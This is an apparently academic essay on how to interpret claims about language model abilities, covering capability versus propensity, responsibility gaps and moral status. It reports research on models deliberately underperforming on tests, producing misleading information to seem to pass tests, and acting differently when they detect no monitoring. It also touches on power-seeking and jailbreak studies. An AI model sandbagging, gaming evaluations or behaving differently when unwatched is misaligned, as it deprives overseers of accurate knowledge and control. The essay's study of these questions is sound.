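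Researchers have found that language models sometimes underperform deliberately. A model can do this without having beliefs and desires. It only has to be goal-directed, doing worse on a test when a high score would get in the way of its goal and better when a high score would help.

Success is harder to fake than failure, so if a model succeeds on a fair test without cheating, the result is good evidence of ability whether or not the model is an agent. Tests of good conduct, however, are meant to find out whether a model will behave well, and a model that does so throughout the test has shown only that it can, which hardly anyone doubted. Chai and Railton report that language models have produced misleading information that made them seem to pass tests, and so helped them avoid constraints on pursuing their goals.

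### Measuring what a model will do

Harding and Sharadin recognise this second question in a footnote. When we care how often a model will do something in practice, they write, it makes sense to measure and report its *propensity* to try. If a model never does the thing except by trying, the two measurements fit together as follows:

P(φ) = P(try) × P(φ | try)

Here P(φ) is the chance that the model φs when asked, P(try) is its propensity to try, and P(φ | try) is its chance of success when it tries. Suppose model A tries to write malware on 90 per cent of requests and succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, while model B tries on 10 per cent and succeeds in 90 per cent. Each produces working malware on 9 per cent of requests, so a tester who counted only working programs would rate them equally dangerous. But if someone found a prompt that made both models try every time, A would produce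 working malware on 10 per cent of requests and B on 90 per cent.

Some testers already count reasonable attempts as successes. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2023 study of prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, in which Zou and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. Zou and colleagues used this standard because models differ in how well they can do these tasks, such as giving correct instructions for building a bomb.

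Things that aren't agents have propensities too. A car may tend to stall, for example. But a goal-directed model's propensities depend on its goals and circumstances, so they may change suddenly even if users' requests don't. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish how reliably a disposition appears in given conditions from how wide a range of conditions brings it out. A dog may always sit when its master tells it to but ignore everyone else. Similarly, a model might attempt something only when it detects no monitoring, so the rate that testers measured while monitoring it would be a poor guide to its behavior when it detects none.

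They also observe that people may call a dog aggressive as a precaution even if it is quite unlikely to attack. Likewise, a model's propensity of one in a thousand may be acceptable for rude replies but far too high for attacks on a hospital's computers.

Propensity is especially important for actions nobody has requested. Dung discusses the fear that an advanced system might seek power because power would help with whatever goal it had. He argues that a system without goals wouldn't seek power systematically. If a system depended on people to start it or carry out its plans, they could stop helping once they noticed what it was doing. To gain power, it would probably also need to plan many steps ahead. The ability to plan is part of the danger, but two systems that plan equally well may differ in whether they have a goal that power would serve.

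### Whose ability it is

A model that can't write malware by itself may still enable novices to write it, for example by explaining their errors well. Conversely, a model may be able to write malware without novices benefiting, because a filter blocks the output or they don't know how to run it. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction between what a model can do and what its users can do with it to HELM, a large project for evaluating language models. HELM's designers didn't tailor prompts to each model, arguing that prompts should count as user behaviour. What users can do with ordinary prompts may well be worth knowing, but it differs from what the model can do.

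If the model is an intentional agent, "using" may be the wrong word for what people do with it. A burglar can open a safe using a drill. If he hires a locksmith instead, he can get the safe opened, but he still can't open safes himself. Likewise, novices who can persuade an agent to write malware are able to get malware written, and this ability depends on the agent's willingness as well as on their own access and skill. Someone defending a hospital's computers will care just as much about this ability as about the ability to write malware using a tool.

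An ability can also belong to a user even if she owes it to an agent's help. Chai and Railton describe AI systems in smart glasses that guide the wearer through a task. If a woman uses such glasses to mend her boiler, she is the one who has mended it. The system isn't able to mend boilers because it can't hold a spanner. This remains true if the system is an agent, which would make it like a plumber giving advice over the phone.

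### Who answers for the result

If the model is only a tool, responsibility for an attack falls on the novice who asked for the malware, and perhaps on the company that made it easy to get. Little changes if the model is an intentional agent but not a responsible one. An adult who sends a small child to steal sweets can't pass any of the blame to the child. If the model is also a responsible agent, it can be blamed too, but that needn't make the novice less to blame, just as someone who hires a burglar is no less guilty because the burglar is also guilty.

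Blame is harder to assign when nobody asked for the harmful action. Kasirzadeh and McGeer discuss what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, which arises when a system makes a choice for which we would hold a person responsible, but the system is not a fitting target for blame and no human is closely enough connected to the choice to be responsible for it either. The designers may be responsible for building the system or for delegating a decision to it, but this isn't the same as being responsible for the choice itself.

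Societies avoid such gaps with young children by keeping them out of positions where they could do great harm. Some writers recommend doing the same with autonomous AI systems. Others would allow the systems but make their developers liable even when the developers weren't directly at fault. A more optimistic group hopes to build systems that we could fairly hold responsible. Kasirzadeh and McGeer include List in this group.

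Kasirzadeh and McGeer's own argument supports the optimists up to a point. Following Ryle, they say that a skilled agent applies a standard to her own performance rather than merely meeting it, as an accurate clock does. She notices her mistakes, learns from criticism, and treats features of her situation as reasons to act one way rather than another. She can therefore explain what she did, which makes her answerable for it. An artificial system that responded to reasons in this way would be a responsible agent in the most basic sense. They don't claim that any system does so yet. A program that improves at a game may only be increasing its rewards, without understanding why one strategy is better than another. But they find it plausible that the difference is one of degree.

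A system can have basic responsibility without moral responsibility, because it might understand why its chess move was bad but not why its lie was wrong. Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask whether corrective feedback could also teach it moral reasons, and whether it would then make sense to hold it to account. That depends on the purpose. A system that learns from criticism is a suitable target if the aim is to improve future behaviour, but if the aim is to make wrongdoers suffer, the system has to be able to suffer. They suggest that we may want wrongdoers to suffer partly because we think they didn't care enough about others, and suffering makes the wrong vivid to them. In that case, we might lose nothing useful by leaving suffering out of our dealings with AI systems. They admit that some worry about responsibility gaps would remain.

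It is also unclear which model would receive the correction. Harding and Sharadin count a model that has been trained further as a new model, so the model that has learned the lesson isn't the one that did the harm. Criticism during a conversation doesn't produce a new model, but its effect usually ends with the conversation. It may make more sense to hold the deployed product to account, since it keeps its name through many updates, much as a company remains liable after its staff have changed.

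Chai and Railton compare AI agents with companies. Regulators can fine a company, declare it bankrupt or break it up without supposing that it has a unified mind or moral emotions. The company only needs to be able to pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and respond to benefits and harms. If AI agents can do the same, this kind of accountability doesn't require them to be responsible agents in the way people are. The comparison is less helpful for penalties, because a fined company loses its own money, whereas a model owns nothing, so its developer would have to pay.

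Responsibility for failing to act also depends on which kind of ability the agent has. Kittle repeats an example in which someone has tied Ben, an excellent swimmer, to a chair, and he watches a child drown. Ben still has the general ability to swim, but we don't blame him, because he doesn't have the specific ability to swim to the child. Similarly, if a model that could be held responsible wrote a warning and a filter deleted it, the model wouldn't be to blame for the user's ignorance. A laboratory test of the model's abilities wouldn't settle what we could blame it for failing to do elsewhere.

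### Whether the model matters for its own sake

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. For example, someone who kicks a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog, not just the neighbour. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences. Several philosophers, including Shelly Kagan and François Kammerer, have expressed sympathy for the view that some form of agency is enough, even without consciousness. Dung doesn't commit to this view, but he considers which form of agency it would require.

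Things can help or hinder a system that has goals, so it has interests in at least a thin sense. On Dung's undemanding notion of a goal, this is true even of bacteria, and few people think that bacteria matter for their own sake. Dung therefore considers minimal goal-directedness necessary but not sufficient for moral status based on agency, because it doesn't ensure that a being's interests matter to the being itself. Long-term planning gives a being interests in its future, which may help explain why killing it would be wrong, but an interest doesn't matter to a being just because it concerns the future.

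A better candidate, which Dung takes from Jonathan Birch, is the capacity to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, since a being that does this cares about its interests. This version of the argument requires a sophisticated intentional agent, though not a morally responsible one.

Defenders of the sentience view can reply that reflection without feeling isn't caring. A company's board may review its strategy and vote to keep it. Chai and Railton regard companies as agents in their own right, yet hardly anyone thinks that dissolving a company wrongs the company itself, rather than its staff and owners. Someone who bases moral status on agency can answer that the directors reflect for the company, whereas an artificial agent would reflect for itself. But she would then have to explain why it matters who does the reflecting if moral status doesn't require feeling.

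The two views may disagree about real systems. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have conscious experiences, though they stress how little anyone understands about such experiences. Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness, so his account allows for a being that scores as high as possible on every dimension of agency but feels nothing. He leaves open whether such a being could actually exist.

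Knowing what a model can do doesn't settle which of these views is right, and doesn't establish moral status on either of them. A calculator can multiply, but it has no goals to frustrate. A model may write a ten-year plan for a customer without caring how the plan turns out. It may also be able to write a moving plea for its own survival, as a novelist can for a character. On the agency view, moral status depends on what the model itself wants and whether it endorses those wants, which a list of its abilities doesn't show. Moral status also doesn't require the abilities that testers measure, since a newborn baby matters a great deal and has almost none of them.

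"The model is able to suffer" is an exception, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to think that the model matters morally. That reason comes from the verb "suffer", just as the verb "deceive" suggests an intention. CAMA wouldn't help determine whether the sentence is true, because suffering isn't something a being succeeds in doing by trying.

Each of these changes leaves some part of our ability claims as it was:

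| If the model is an agent and | Sense of "agent" needed | What stays the same | What must be revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| it literally tries to do things | Intentional | CAMA's definition of a capability | The behavioural test, which can mistake failed attempts for refusals and pretence for failed attempts |
| it never tries to do a certain thing | Intentional | The question of what would happen if it tried | The use of probability to measure which actions are available |
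| it can hold back | Goal-directed | Success in a fair test as evidence of ability | Failure as evidence of inability; propensity needs its own measurement |
| it takes part in what users do | Intentional for acting, responsible for taking blame | The importance of what users can achieve with its help | The description of the model as a tool, and possibly who is to blame |
| it reflects on its own interests | Intentional, and only if agency is enough for moral status | Claims about what it can do | What people may do to it |
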